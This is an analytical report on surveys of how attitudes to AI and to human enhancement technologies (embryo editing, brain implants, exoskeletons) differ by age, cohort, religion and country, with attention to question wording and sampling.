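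Flanders and Nungsari trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict who would answer "good" and who "bad" from 287 other survey items, then tested it on people who were not in the training data. Given one random person who answered "good" and one who answered "bad", the model correctly identified which was which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The strongest predictor was whether people thought science and technology were making the world better or worse. Flanders and Nungsari then built separate models for each country, repeating the process on ten random divisions of the respondents. The science question was among the ten strongest predictors in at least half of the runs in 20 of the 24 countries, while birth year was in only four.

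Young and old may still disagree in the other 20 countries. Flanders and Nungsari don't report the percentage of each age group who favour AI, and a predictor's rank is a poor substitute. Email use, religious belief and education all tend to differ between generations, so birth year adds little to a model that already includes them. The ranking is also noisy, since two runs for the same country typically shared only about four of their top ten predictors. Almost everyone answered within a couple of years, so birth year in this model is effectively the same as age.

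The study offers only hints about stage of life. University education and finishing education later were both associated with favourable predictions. Later cohorts have had more schooling in most countries, so this analysis would attribute to education some of what might look like a generational difference.

The finding about science is much firmer, and Rice and Wu's older data support it. People's view of the effects of science was the strongest individual influence in their analysis too, and it was significant in 19 of 20 economies, while age was significant in only six. But the finding doesn't hold everywhere. Flanders and Nungsari trained a model on 23 countries at a time and used it to predict answers in the remaining one. It did little better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco. The study sorted countries into three groups, and the group made up of these four had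 the most favourable average view of AI but the least optimism about science.

### Dates, wording and missing people

| | Fieldwork | What people judged | Left out of the percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and Wu | December 2019 to March 2020 | Good or bad for society | "Both", "neither", "don't know" and refusals |
| Flanders and Nungsari | Began in 2024 (16 samples) or 2025 (8) | Good or bad for humanity | "Not heard of AI", "don't know" and no answer |
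| Poushter and colleagues | January to June 2025 | Concern or excitement about daily life | Nobody |

All of this fieldwork started before the American survey of June 2026, in which young adults had nearly caught up with older adults. Each country took part in the World Values Survey once, so differences between countries can't be separated from differences in when they were surveyed.

The last column of the table matters most for comparing age groups. In a hypothetical country, 60% of young people think AI is good, 30% think it is bad and 10% have never heard of it. Among older people, the figures are 30%, 15% and 55%. A researcher could truthfully report that young people are twice as likely as older people to approve of AI, that they are twice as likely to disapprove, or that, among people with an opinion, two thirds of both groups approve.

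Fewer than half of adults in India and Kenya had heard even a little about AI in 2025. The World Values Survey recorded nobody in Morocco or Singapore who had not heard of AI, but this may reflect how interviewers asked or coded the question rather than universal awareness. Flanders and Nungsari found that counting "don't know" answers as a lack of opinion would change the share of people with an opinion in one country by 32 percentage points.

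Missing answers can also make an age gap look smaller. Poushter and colleagues note that older adults were less likely to respond in ten of the 19 countries with a significant difference, including Greece and Brazil. The published percentages include people who didn't answer, so concern among older people who did answer was somewhat higher than reported.

Translation is a smaller problem for age gaps than for national averages. "Concerned" has no exact equivalent in many languages, and the similar French word *concerné* means "affected". If a translation makes a question sound more alarming to everyone, concern rises at every age and the gap stays about the same. The gap changes only if young and old understand the word differently, which is more likely with "artificial intelligence" than with "concerned". Flanders and Nungsari point out that a shared codebook can't establish that the national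 versions are equivalent.

In poorer countries, polls that recruit only online miss people without internet access, so their samples are more urban and educated than the population. Pew's results suggest that these polls understate concern about AI, since people with less education or less internet use tend to be more concerned. They probably also understate the age gap, because older people who join online panels in poor countries are less typical of their age group than young people who do. Pew avoided these problems by interviewing face to face in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria.

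### How far the American pattern travels

The age gap in the United States was much more typical a year earlier. McClain and Park's American figures use different age groups from the international ones, but they can be matched by comparing the under-30s plus a quarter of the 30-to-49s with everyone over 50. This gives a gap of about 16 points in August 2024, close to the international median of 17, then 7 points in June 2025, which matches the published figure, and roughly zero in June 2026. It is common for older people to worry more than younger people in rich countries and Latin America, and the United States moved away from that pattern.

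It is less clear whether other countries are following. In 2025, young adults in Australia (42%) and Canada (36%) were the most concerned after young Americans, so those countries are natural places to look first for a similar change. *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission has found the same fear among younger workers in Europe. That doesn't show that the age gap is closing there, because older Europeans may have become more worried too.

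Two surveys from September 2026, each covering 37 countries, show how much attitudes toward AI differ between countries. Gallup found that optimism about AI outweighs concern overall, but that worry is high in Western countries (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew found pessimism about jobs and inequality (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*), and people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect job losses (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

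If worry about starting a career changed young Americans' minds, the age gap should narrow next in high-income countries where people expect AI to cut jobs, and hardly at all in middle-income ones. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 age gaps in countries that Pew surveyed both years would test this. National totals can't, because the American total barely moved while the young and the middle-aged swapped positions. If the gap closed in Australia and Canada but stayed wide in Brazil and Mexico, that would fit the career explanation well. If it closed in all four at once, young people's reaction to AI itself would be the more likely cause.

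## Age and willingness to let AI act and decide

Most of the age gaps described so far come from questions about how people feel about AI in general, which is a poor guide to what they would let an AI system do. Someone who dislikes the spread of AI may still want software to check their X-ray, and even daily chatbot users may refuse to take orders from one. General feelings also don't show how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Younger and older people differ on both, but often by a different amount than on general concern, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

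### Robots in Europe, 2012 to 2017

Interviewers for the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, asked people about AI autonomy in March 2012, December 2014 and March 2017, although the questionnaire used the word "robot". It described a robot as a machine that can help people in everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction". Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed the answers of 80,396 people aged 15 and over in 27 countries. The interviews were face to face, with a new sample each time.

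People answered three questions about robots in general, which gave each person a score from 0 to 9, with 9 the most favourable. For particular tasks, people rated how comfortable they would feel, also from 0 to 9. The last column of the table shows how much the score differs for each extra ten years of age, among people of the same sex, schooling and type of job.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 | Per ten years of age |
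|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 | −0.01 |
| A robot helping you at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 | −0.09 |
| A robot operating on you | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 | +0.08 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 | −0.18 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 | −0.17 |

The general score fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in five years, and comfort with robots at work fell by 0.3, nearly all of it after 2014. These are large shifts, as Gnambs and Appel point out that campaigns designed to change attitudes achieve about 0.22 on average. They suspect that news coverage of robots taking jobs was responsible, but they had no data on what respondents had read or watched. In 2017, people still accepted robots most readily at work, and comfort with robot surgery and driverless cars had risen slightly.

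Cohort replacement alone can't explain the 0.92-point fall in the average score for work. The population aged 15 and over spans about seventy birth years, so roughly a fourteenth of it turns over in five years. To cause the whole fall, the newcomers would have had to score about 13 points below the people they replaced, but the scale spans only 9 points.

Age made almost no difference to views of robots in general, but it made some difference on particular tasks. A 70-year-old scored about 0.9 lower on care robots and 0.85 lower on driverless cars than an otherwise similar 20-year-old. The gap on driverless cars was the same size as the one between men and women. The driving figures are nearly a decade old, and hardly any Europeans could have ridden in a driverless car at the time.

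Surgery is the exception, because older people were slightly more comfortable with it after adjustment for schooling and jobs. In the unadjusted 2017 data, they were slightly less comfortable. They had spent fewer years in education on average, and people with less education were warier of robot surgeons. The adjusted figure compares people of different ages with the same schooling, so it is the wrong one for predicting whether later cohorts will accept robot surgeons more readily, since longer schooling is one of the main ways in which those cohorts differ.

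### Older people and older countries

Gnambs and Appel also found that age mattered more between countries than within them. Each extra percentage point of residents aged 65 or over went with a general score 0.09 higher, meaning a more favorable attitude toward robots. A country with 2.5 points more older people therefore scored about 0.2 higher, several times the difference between a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old in the same country. Within a country, older people were not more favorable to robots than younger people.

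Older people can be less favourable to robots than younger people in the same country, even if countries with older populations are more favourable overall. Suppose that 15% of the people in one country are over 65, and that younger residents rate robots 5.5 on average and older residents 5.4. In another country 25% are over 65, and the ratings are 6.0 and 5.9. The overall average is then about 5.5 in the first country and 6.0 in the second, because something about the older country has raised the score at every age. Gnambs and Appel think it is a shortage of young people to do necessary work, especially in elderly care, which gives a 20-year-old as much reason as a 70-year-old to welcome help from machines.

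That explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The comparison covers only 27 countries, and countries with older populations differ from those with younger ones in many ways. If a shortage of carers were the cause, the effect should be strongest for care robots, but the comparison used only the general score. Approval of robots also fell between 2012 and 2017, even though Europe's population grew older.

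The same reversal appears with experience of robots. In the 2017 survey, Europeans who had used a robot rated robots 0.47 standard deviations higher than those who hadn't. Austrians were more likely to have used one (20%, against 14% across Europe), but their ratings were among the lowest.

Austria is also the only place in these data with something like a cohort effect. A regression on the 2017 answers let the effect of age differ between Austria, Germany and the rest of the EU, controlling for sex, schooling and job type. It found no special age pattern in Germany, but Austrians scored further below other Europeans the older they were. The gap was 0.06 standard deviations at age 30, 0.18 at 50 and 0.31 at 70.

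The data don't establish that this is a cohort effect. Comparing Austria with other countries removes the effect of ageing on Europeans generally, but one survey isn't enough to separate being born in Austria in 1947 from being 70 in Austria. The gap also widens steadily with age, by about 0.06 per decade, with no jump at any particular birth year. The 2012 and 2014 surveys could help, because if this is a cohort effect, each cohort's distance from other Europeans should stay the same as it ages. But five years is a short time to detect that, and the 2017 sample had only about 1,000 Austrians.

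### Which decisions Americans would hand over

Quinnipiac University asked Americans in April 2025 whether they would be comfortable with an AI tool doing four kinds of task. In March 2026 it asked whether they would accept an AI supervisor and whether they supported two military uses of AI. The table gives the percentage of each generation who said yes.

| | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby Boomers | Silent |
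|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applications | 36 | 33 | 32 | 26 | 21 |
| Screening loan applications | 26 | 33 | 29 | 23 | 23 |
| Screening health insurance claims | 19 | 28 | 26 | 20 | 21 |
| Helping police identify suspects | 62 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 52 |
| Supervising your work | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Selecting military targets | 24 | 27 | 42 | 49 | 47 |
| Military surveillance | 36 | 44 | 49 | 53 | 48 |

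The margin of error for Generation Z is probably between 6 and 8 points, so small differences mean little. Even so, willingness to delegate to AI clearly does not rise or fall consistently with age. Generation Z was the most comfortable with AI in hiring, even though its members are the most likely to be applying for jobs, but it was among the least comfortable with AI judging insurance claims.

The question about police using AI to identify suspects is the closest of these to the courts, though identifying a suspect is very different from deciding guilt or a sentence. Generation Z was the most comfortable and Millennials the least, a gap of 16 points between neighbouring generations. Theories of ageing or digital upbringing don't predict this pattern.

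Comfort with AI in hiring declines steadily with age, but even in Generation Z, 62% were uncomfortable with it. Generation Z respondents were more likely than Baby Boomers to say they would work for an AI supervisor (18% against 13%), but also slightly more likely to say they would not (82% against 80%), because more Boomers had no opinion.

The generations differ sharply on military use of AI. In Quinnipiac University's March 2026 figures, 69% of Generation Z opposed using AI to select targets, compared with 40% of Baby Boomers. Party explains some of this gap, since 72% of Democrats were opposed and only 27% of Republicans, but it can't explain all of it. For party alone to produce a 29-point gap, the share of Democrats would have to be about 64 percentage points higher in Generation Z than among Baby Boomers, and the share of Republicans that much lower (29 ÷ 45 = 0.64). Young people may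 also trust the armed forces less, whatever technology they use. Without a matching question about officers choosing targets, there is no way to know how much of the opposition is to AI.

The closest evidence on civilian government concerns the results people expect from AI, not whether they would let it act or decide. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March 2026 how AI would affect the effectiveness of government services over ten years. Among adults under 30, 36% expected a negative effect, as did 39% of those aged 30 to 49 and 22% or 23% of people over 50. Many older people were unsure, and excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap between the youngest and oldest to about 12 points.

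### Keeping a person involved

Quinnipiac's question about medical scans comes closest to testing whether people would let AI decide alone. It asked whether, if an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading scans, they would rely on the AI alone, a human alone or both. No more than 4% of any generation chose the AI alone. In every generation from the youngest through the Baby Boomers, 81% to 85% chose both. In the Silent Generation, 71% chose both and many others had no opinion.

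Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, sees this as a sign of distrust in AI. He may be right, but "both" is also attractive because it seems to have no downside. A second reader takes time and money, and a less accurate one may overrule a correct result. A question that made people choose between the AI and the human could well reveal an age gap that this one does not show.

Asking AI for advice is a milder kind of delegation, because the person still decides. In the same poll, 24% of Generation Z had used AI for personal advice, compared with 6% of Baby Boomers. Part of that gap is because fewer Boomers use AI at all, but the shares are still about 29% and 11% after leaving out people who had never used it or gave no answer. Among AI users, Generation Z and Baby Boomers were about equally likely to have asked for medical advice (28% and 27%), and Generation X was the most likely,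 at 35%. Older people have more medical questions, which may offset their being less comfortable with the tools.

Most polls on AI agents acting without supervision cover the public as a whole. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. But in a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing harm.

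The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Of all voters surveyed, 86% wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems, compared with 74% of those aged 18 to 34. Similarly, 84% of all voters and 77% of the younger group said Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI. Younger voters were much more divided about government review of the most capable models, with 50% preferring compulsory to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

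These differences are uncertain. The margin of error for a single age group may be as wide as 9 points, and the 26% of young voters who didn't endorse an off switch include those who were unsure. The statements about the off switch and Congress were presented without counterarguments, and people tend to agree with such statements. Young respondents differed most from everyone else on compulsory review, where respondents had to choose between two options.

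### How likely people think disaster is

National estimates of how many Americans fear an AI catastrophe range from about a quarter to nearly three quarters, depending on the question:

- In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.
- YouGov found 41% very or somewhat concerned that "a technology", not specifically AI, would cause the end of the human race.
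- Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

People can be concerned about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it very improbable, so the first figure should be much higher than the last. Someone who puts the chance at 2% still has good reason to be concerned.

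Jain's figures also raise doubts about how firmly people hold these beliefs. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI off that list. About 2% thought extinction was likely and did rank AI highly. That is roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely, only slightly above the rate for all voters. Perhaps people feel that nothing can be done, or think the danger is far away. Many may also have picked an answer to an unfamiliar question and would give a different one next month.

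Question wording and sampling can change the age gap as much as they change the totals. The AI Policy Institute asked whether people were more excited about the growth of AI or more concerned about its risks. The share who were more concerned was 41% among people aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those 65 and over, a gap of 32 points. In the same month, Pew's question about AI in daily life produced a gap of only 4 points. The word "risks" may have affected older people more, but wording seems unlikely to fully explain why 26% of the institute's youngest voters were mainly excited, compared with 11% of Pew's under-30s. The institute surveyed likely voters from panels that anyone can join, while Pew recruits at random. Young people who volunteer for online surveys may be more enthusiastic about technology than others their age.

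The age gap can reverse from one poll to another. In April 2025, Quinnipiac found that 68% of Generation Z and 58% of Baby Boomers expected AI to do more good than harm to medical advances. Less than a year later, Annenberg found that 43% of under-30s and 63% of over-65s expected a positive effect on medical research. Unlike Quinnipiac, Annenberg offered an "equal" option. Young people had also become more negative about AI between the polls, so it's hard to say how much each factor contributed.

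Concern about AI has also become more politically divided, though this has probably had little effect on age differences. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% in 2026. Young adults are more liberal than their elders, but at the 2026 rates, replacing 20 conservatives with liberals in every hundred members of a generation would raise its overall concern by only about 3 points.

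### Stopping or slowing advanced AI

Support for halting AI depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The ban was chosen by 63% when the alternative was no regulation, but by 21% when it was mandatory safety standards. Similarly, in Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred slowing down. By contrast, Common Dreams reports that more than two thirds of likely voters backed a proposal in Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking and can resist being shut down. That poll asked about a single proposal, so people who preferred a slower pace had little choice but to support it.

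The most useful source on age is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", which said that supporters promise enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks. Then 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm that people could control it and make it safe. Of that 64%, 45% were 55 or older, but the published profile does not show what share of each age group held these views.

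The share of each age group that was cautious can be roughly estimated. People aged 55 and over are about 38% of American adults. If they were also 38% of the sample, cautious older people made up 29% of all respondents (0.45 × 64), so about 76% of older people were cautious (29 ÷ 38). The same calculation gives about 57% for people under 55. On this estimate, older Americans were about 19 points more likely to oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions.

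Only 14% of people aged 55 and over thought governments or technical limits would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 28% of those under 55. So the older group's greater caution doesn't come from thinking the technology is far-fetched. But the interviews took place in autumn 2025, and young Americans grew markedly more concerned about AI over the following months.

### What the young worry about

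In all thirteen areas of life covered by Annenberg's 2026 surveys, adults under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to expect harm, though the size of the gap varied widely.

| Percentage expecting a negative effect on… | 18–29 | 65+ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 67 | 35 | 32 |
| Household utility costs | 53 | 25 | 28 |
| Education and skills | 51 | 29 | 22 |
| The creative arts | 53 | 32 | 21 |
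| Employment and jobs | 69 | 50 | 19 |
| Children's safety online | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Personal privacy | 72 | 64 | 8 |

Older people were more often unsure. Excluding unsure respondents narrows the gap to about 25 points on the environment and about 5 on privacy, but doesn't remove it. In line with these worries, young people were also more likely to oppose new data centres in their area. In June and July, 70% of under-30s opposed them, compared with 57% of over-65s.

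Young Americans expect more harm from AI's effects on daily life than older Americans do, especially on the environment and the cost of living, and they are more opposed to its use in war. They seem less worried that powerful AI might escape human control, or at least less insistent on strict safeguards. Neither group is more worried on every issue, and the two share most of the same fears about privacy, children and jobs.

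The evidence that young people are more relaxed about losing control is weaker. It comes from an online panel whose young members were unusually enthusiastic about AI, and from a survey that is already a year old. Annenberg, which draws its respondents at random, did not find young people less supportive of regulation in general. In its summer survey, 74% of under-30s thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over.

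## Attitudes to human enhancement by age and cohort

Few people have met anyone with a brain implant, and hardly anyone has met a child whose genes were edited before birth. Opinions on human enhancement therefore rest mostly on imagination, while most young adults now judge AI from having used it. This makes enhancement a useful comparison. If young people are generally more willing than older people to accept new technology, they should also be more open to enhancement, even if they have come to dislike chatbots.

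### What Pew asked in 2016 and 2021

In March 2016, Pew Research Center asked 4,726 American adults about three technologies for healthy people: gene editing to give a baby a much lower risk of serious disease, a brain chip to improve concentration and thinking, and transfusions of synthetic blood for speed, strength and stamina. *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to ‘Enhance’ Human Abilities* (2016) reports that 48% would want the gene editing for their baby, 35% would want the synthetic blood and 32% would want the chip. Between 63% and 69% were worried about each technology. Religious people were much warier than others, and women were warier than men, but differences by age were modest at most.

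Pew asked about human enhancement again in November 2021, in the same survey that first asked how people felt about AI. The sample was 10,260 adults, according to SF Magazine. This time Pew also asked about six goals without naming any technique. The table shows five of them, and its last row shows the same people's answers about AI.

| November 2021, % of adults | Excited | Concerned | Equally both |
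|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing serious diseases | about 67 | 11 | 22 |
| Hearing far beyond the typical range | 47 | 24 | 29 |
| Greatly increased strength for lifting | 44 | 27 | 28 |
| Seeing patterns far beyond what is typical | 41 | 28 | 31 |
| Living decades longer | 41 | 29 | 30 |
| More AI in daily life | 18 | 37 | 45 |

The sixth goal, processing information much faster and more accurately, excited 47%. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* found that adults aged 18 to 29 were generally more favourable to these changes than older groups, especially to greater strength and sharper sight.

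The results for strength and sight are surprising. Ageing weakens both muscles and eyes, so if older people saw enhancement as a way to regain what they had lost, they should have been keenest on these two abilities. Pew probably discouraged that interpretation by describing abilities far above the typical person's. Even so, the result counts against the idea that older people implicitly interpret enhancement as restoration.

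The modest age differences of 2016 and the clearer ones of 2021 may both be accurate. The 2016 questions described something a doctor would put into a body or an embryo, while the 2021 questions described six goals without any surgery. Young adults may like these goals more than older adults do but not be much more willing to accept the procedures.

### Editing the genes of embryos

Gene editing has the longest run of American questions, and the purpose of the edit matters more than anything else in them.

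| Purpose | Year | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth | 2018 | 72% appropriate |
| Treating a disease that a person has now | 2021 | 71% in favour |
| Reducing the baby's risk of serious disease later in life | 2018 | 60% appropriate |
| The same, for one's own baby | 2021 | 48% would want it |
| Making a baby more attractive | 2021 | 5% in favour |

The 2018 figures come from a Pew survey of 2,537 adults, which Medical Xpress (2018) summarised. Most respondents also thought that editing a baby to raise its intelligence would take technology too far. The rows of the table don't measure quite the same thing, because people can call a use appropriate without being willing to choose it. The 2021 questions about treatment and attractiveness also let people answer that they were unsure, and about a fifth did. But a fall from about 70% to 5% is far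 too large for differences in wording to explain.

Attitudes depend on the size of an enhancement as well as its purpose. In 2016, 47% thought it appropriate to use synthetic blood if it brought people up to their own peak abilities, but only 28% thought so if it took them far above any human known to date.

In both 2016 and 2021, 48% of Americans wanted gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of disease. This flat total gives little evidence about cohorts, because about a tenth of the adult population changed between the two surveys. If the newcomers had been 20 points more favourable than the people they replaced, the total would have risen by only 2 points, which is about the margin of error.

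The age, period and cohort slopes are no easier to separate. Age gaps are small in each survey (a − c near zero) and attitudes did not change between surveys (p + c near zero), so a ≈ c ≈ −p. The natural reading is that all three are near zero. Ageing and later birth could instead each make people more favourable while events make everyone less favourable, but nobody has offered a reason to expect these effects to cancel out.

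Age differences in attitudes to human enhancement are hard to find when many people know little about a technology and haven't formed an opinion of it. In 2021, Pew Research Center found that 8% of respondents had heard a lot about editing embryos to reduce disease risk and 44% had heard nothing. When asked whether widespread use of the technique would be good or bad for society, 39% weren't sure.

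Making gene-edited babies is still illegal, but that may change soon. In *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*, Stein (2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York startup that hopes to prove that the benefits of repairing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks. Such repairs are among the uses with the most public support in the table.

### Choosing among embryos

Couples using in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can already pay for embryo selection. Clinics test their embryos, and companies turn the results into polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes to estimate the chance of a disease or trait.

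In a survey led by researchers at Harvard Medical School, three in four American adults supported using such scores to predict conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and depression. Only about a third approved of predicting traits unrelated to disease. Support for gene editing drops in the same way. The distinction looks like a firm moral line, but less so when people have to make a choice.

In *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, Awad, Colombatto and colleagues asked 1,467 Americans general questions about testing, then had them choose between two embryos. When asked generally, participants were more willing to test for heart disease than for low intelligence or antisocial behaviour, although 61% would test for non-medical traits. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports that when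 choosing between embryos, participants avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease.

Much of the gap between "about a third" and 61% is probably due to how the surveys described the choice. The Harvard-led survey asked about traits unrelated to disease, while Awad and colleagues' examples were misfortunes that parents would want a child to escape. Yet avoiding the embryo with the higher risk of low intelligence is the same act as choosing the one with the higher predicted intelligence. People who reject enhancement in principle may accept a good deal of it when it is described as avoiding a risk.

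Support for enhancement also depends on the method. An article in *Science* compared two ways of improving a child's odds of admission to a top-100 college. According to Laboratory Equipment's *Survey*, 38% would use polygenic screening and 28% gene editing.

There is little evidence on how attitudes to human enhancement differ by age. In November 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative institute that wants Congress to restrict embryo screening, published a YouGov poll of 1,100 adults. Its *Embryo Genetic Screening Polling and Policies* (2025) reports that four in five had at least some concerns about how people could use the screening. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, reports that respondents aged 46 and over were more hesitant than those aged 18 to 45.

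Neither organisation is neutral, and asking people about their "concerns" encourages them to report some. The margin of error for the whole sample was 4.5 points. If the two age groups were about equal in size, a gap of less than about 9 points between them could be due to chance. The direction of the gap does agree with Pew's 2021 finding about young adults.

The dividing line at 46 could reflect life stage, cohort or both, and one poll can't separate them. Most people under 46 can still have children, so a test of embryos might concern them directly. They were also all born after July 1978, when the first child conceived by IVF was born in England, so IVF has existed all their lives.

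### Brain implants

Most Americans favour brain implants as a medical treatment but not as an enhancement. In 2021, 77% favoured chips that would let paralysed people move more. But 78% would not want a chip to make their own thinking faster and more accurate, and 56% thought widespread use of such chips would be bad for society, compared with 13% who thought it would be good.

Opposition to having a chip seems to have grown, from 66% in 2016 to 78% in the later survey. If a tenth of adults were replaced between the surveys, generational replacement alone could explain this rise only if the newcomers were 120 points more opposed than the people they replaced, which is impossible. Either people changed their minds or the two surveys measured different things.

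Differences between Pew's 2016 and 2021 surveys may explain part of the 12-point shift. In 2016 Pew described "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information", while in 2021 it described processing information far more quickly and accurately, without mentioning concentration. Some people might want help concentrating but not want to think faster. Pew also ran the 2016 survey partly by mail, whereas Pew Research Center's *Topline* (2025) notes that its panel surveys between October 2016 and June 2024 were entirely online. The shift is large for such changes in wording and method, but nobody can say how much of it they caused.

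Surgery puts people off. In 2021, 53% said that chips would be more acceptable if implanting them needed no operation, and 59% if people could switch the effects on and off. The newest figures are for non-invasive devices. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (2026) describes a survey of 500 American consumers by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm. It found that 39% were interested in non-invasive brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood, and that 29% would use devices controlled by thought. This is weak evidence, because the sample is small and the firm invests in new technology. Even if the figures are right, people who are interested in non-invasive devices may not be interested in implants.

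### Exoskeletons

People more readily accept exoskeletons, which the wearer can take off. In 2021, 79% favoured them for people with physical limitations, and 62% thought their widespread use would be no different from other ways people have tried to better themselves. Support again depended on purpose, as 49% opposed using them for extra strength in recreation.

Familiarity seems to make people more favorable to these devices. Among people who had heard at least a little about them, 48% thought widespread use would be good for society and 23% thought it would be bad. Among those who had heard nothing, 22% thought it would be good, 26% thought it would be bad, and most of the rest weren't sure. However, people who already like machines are more likely to have read about them. Knowing more about a technology also doesn't reliably lead to liking it. In the same survey, people who knew most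 about the algorithms that social media companies use to detect false information were more likely to call them bad for society (47%) than good (40%).

Under-30s may be more enthusiastic about greater strength because they have more use for it at work. Pew's description of exoskeletons mentioned lifting heavy objects and manual jobs such as building and manufacturing, so the device would be more useful to a 24-year-old warehouse worker than to a 70-year-old retiree. If that is the reason, the gap comes from life stage, and today's young adults will lose interest as they leave physical work.

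Pew's 2021 question described an exoskeleton with "built-in AI", a phrase that meant much less to most people then than it does now. If the question were repeated today and support among young adults had fallen, the cause could be a change in their view of AI, not of exoskeletons.

### Religion and parenthood

Religious commitment divides Americans on enhancement far more than age does. Pew measures it by how important religion is to people, how often they pray and how often they attend services. In 2021, 14% of highly committed people and 43% of those with low commitment thought that widespread embryo editing to reduce disease risk would be good for society. The difference of 29 points compares with 12 points between women (24%) and men (36%). On whether they would want an exoskeleton, the two religious groups were 23 points apart, and on excitement about the six goals they were 15 to 20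 points apart. (A chart title in Rainie, Funk and colleagues (2022), in *Appendix*, has the more religious as the more excited, which must be a slip, since the main text reports the opposite.)

Younger Americans are less religious on average, so religion could produce an age gap in attitudes to enhancement even if age itself had no effect. If the share of people with high religious commitment were 20 points lower among the youngest adults than among the oldest, and the share with low commitment 20 points higher, this difference would make the young about 6 points more likely to approve of embryo editing (0.20 × 29) and 3 to 4 points more likely to be excited by the six goals. An effect of that size might account for most of a modest age gap, but probably not a wide one.

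This calculation is a simple version of Winship and Harding's mechanism method and has the same weakness. It assumes that religion causes the wariness, when both might come from a more general respect for tradition. It also doesn't settle whether the gap is a cohort effect. The part explained by religion is a cohort effect if people born later are less religious for life, but an age effect if people grow more religious as they age.

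Growing secularity can't be the whole explanation, because it predicts rising acceptance. According to Scientific American, the share of people with high religious commitment who thought brain chips would be meddling with nature rose from 65% in 2016 to 81% in 2021, and the share who thought so about gene editing rose from 64% to 72%. The changed descriptions may explain some of this rise. Religious people do not object to every new technology, however. Scientific American notes that scientific developments do not always produce wide religious differences, and cites a 2013 Pew survey on another form of enhancement as an example.

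The religious divide is smaller when the purpose is treatment, but it remains. In 2018, 46% of people with high religious commitment called it appropriate to edit a baby's genes to reduce the risk of later disease and 53% disagreed, according to The Catholic Spirit's *Pew*. In 2021, 57% of highly committed people favoured gene editing to treat an existing disease, compared with 83% of people with low commitment.

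Parents are also more cautious. In 2021, 42% of people with a child under 18 would have wanted the disease-reducing edit for their own baby, compared with 48% of all adults. If parents of minors are about a quarter of adults, the figure for everyone else was about 50%, a gap of 8 points. Parents may know more about what can go wrong, or they may hear the question as a comment on the children they have. They may also be more religious than other adults their age, in which case religion would explain part of the gap.

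Parenthood would affect the age pattern because people are most likely to have young children in their thirties and forties. If half of 30-to-49-year-olds and a tenth of under-30s have young children, and such parents are 8 points less favourable than other adults, parenthood would make the older group about 3 points less favourable (0.4 × 8). If the effect depends on having a child at home, it should fade among people over 60, whose children have grown up, and it can't explain why people over 65 would be warier than people of 25.

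### The same people on AI and enhancement

The November 2021 survey offers the best comparison of attitudes to AI and human enhancement because the same 10,260 people answered questions on both. Under-30s were the least concerned about AI and the most open to enhancing human abilities. A general readiness for new technology among the young would explain both results, as would lower religious commitment or more schooling, since more educated people were more favourable to enhancement.

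By 2026 young people had become nearly as concerned about AI as older people. If their answers in 2021 reflected a lasting openness to technology, they kept very little of it toward AI. It is unclear whether they kept it toward human enhancement, because the American survey series on enhancement stops in 2021. In the dataset list on its page *American Trends Panel Wave 168*, Pew Research Center labels two later surveys, from December 2022 and August 2024, as covering AI and human enhancement. But the August 2024 questions in its *Questionnaire* (2025) are all about AI, and its later article *Computer chips in human brains* still relies on the 2021 finding that 56% called brain chips a bad idea.

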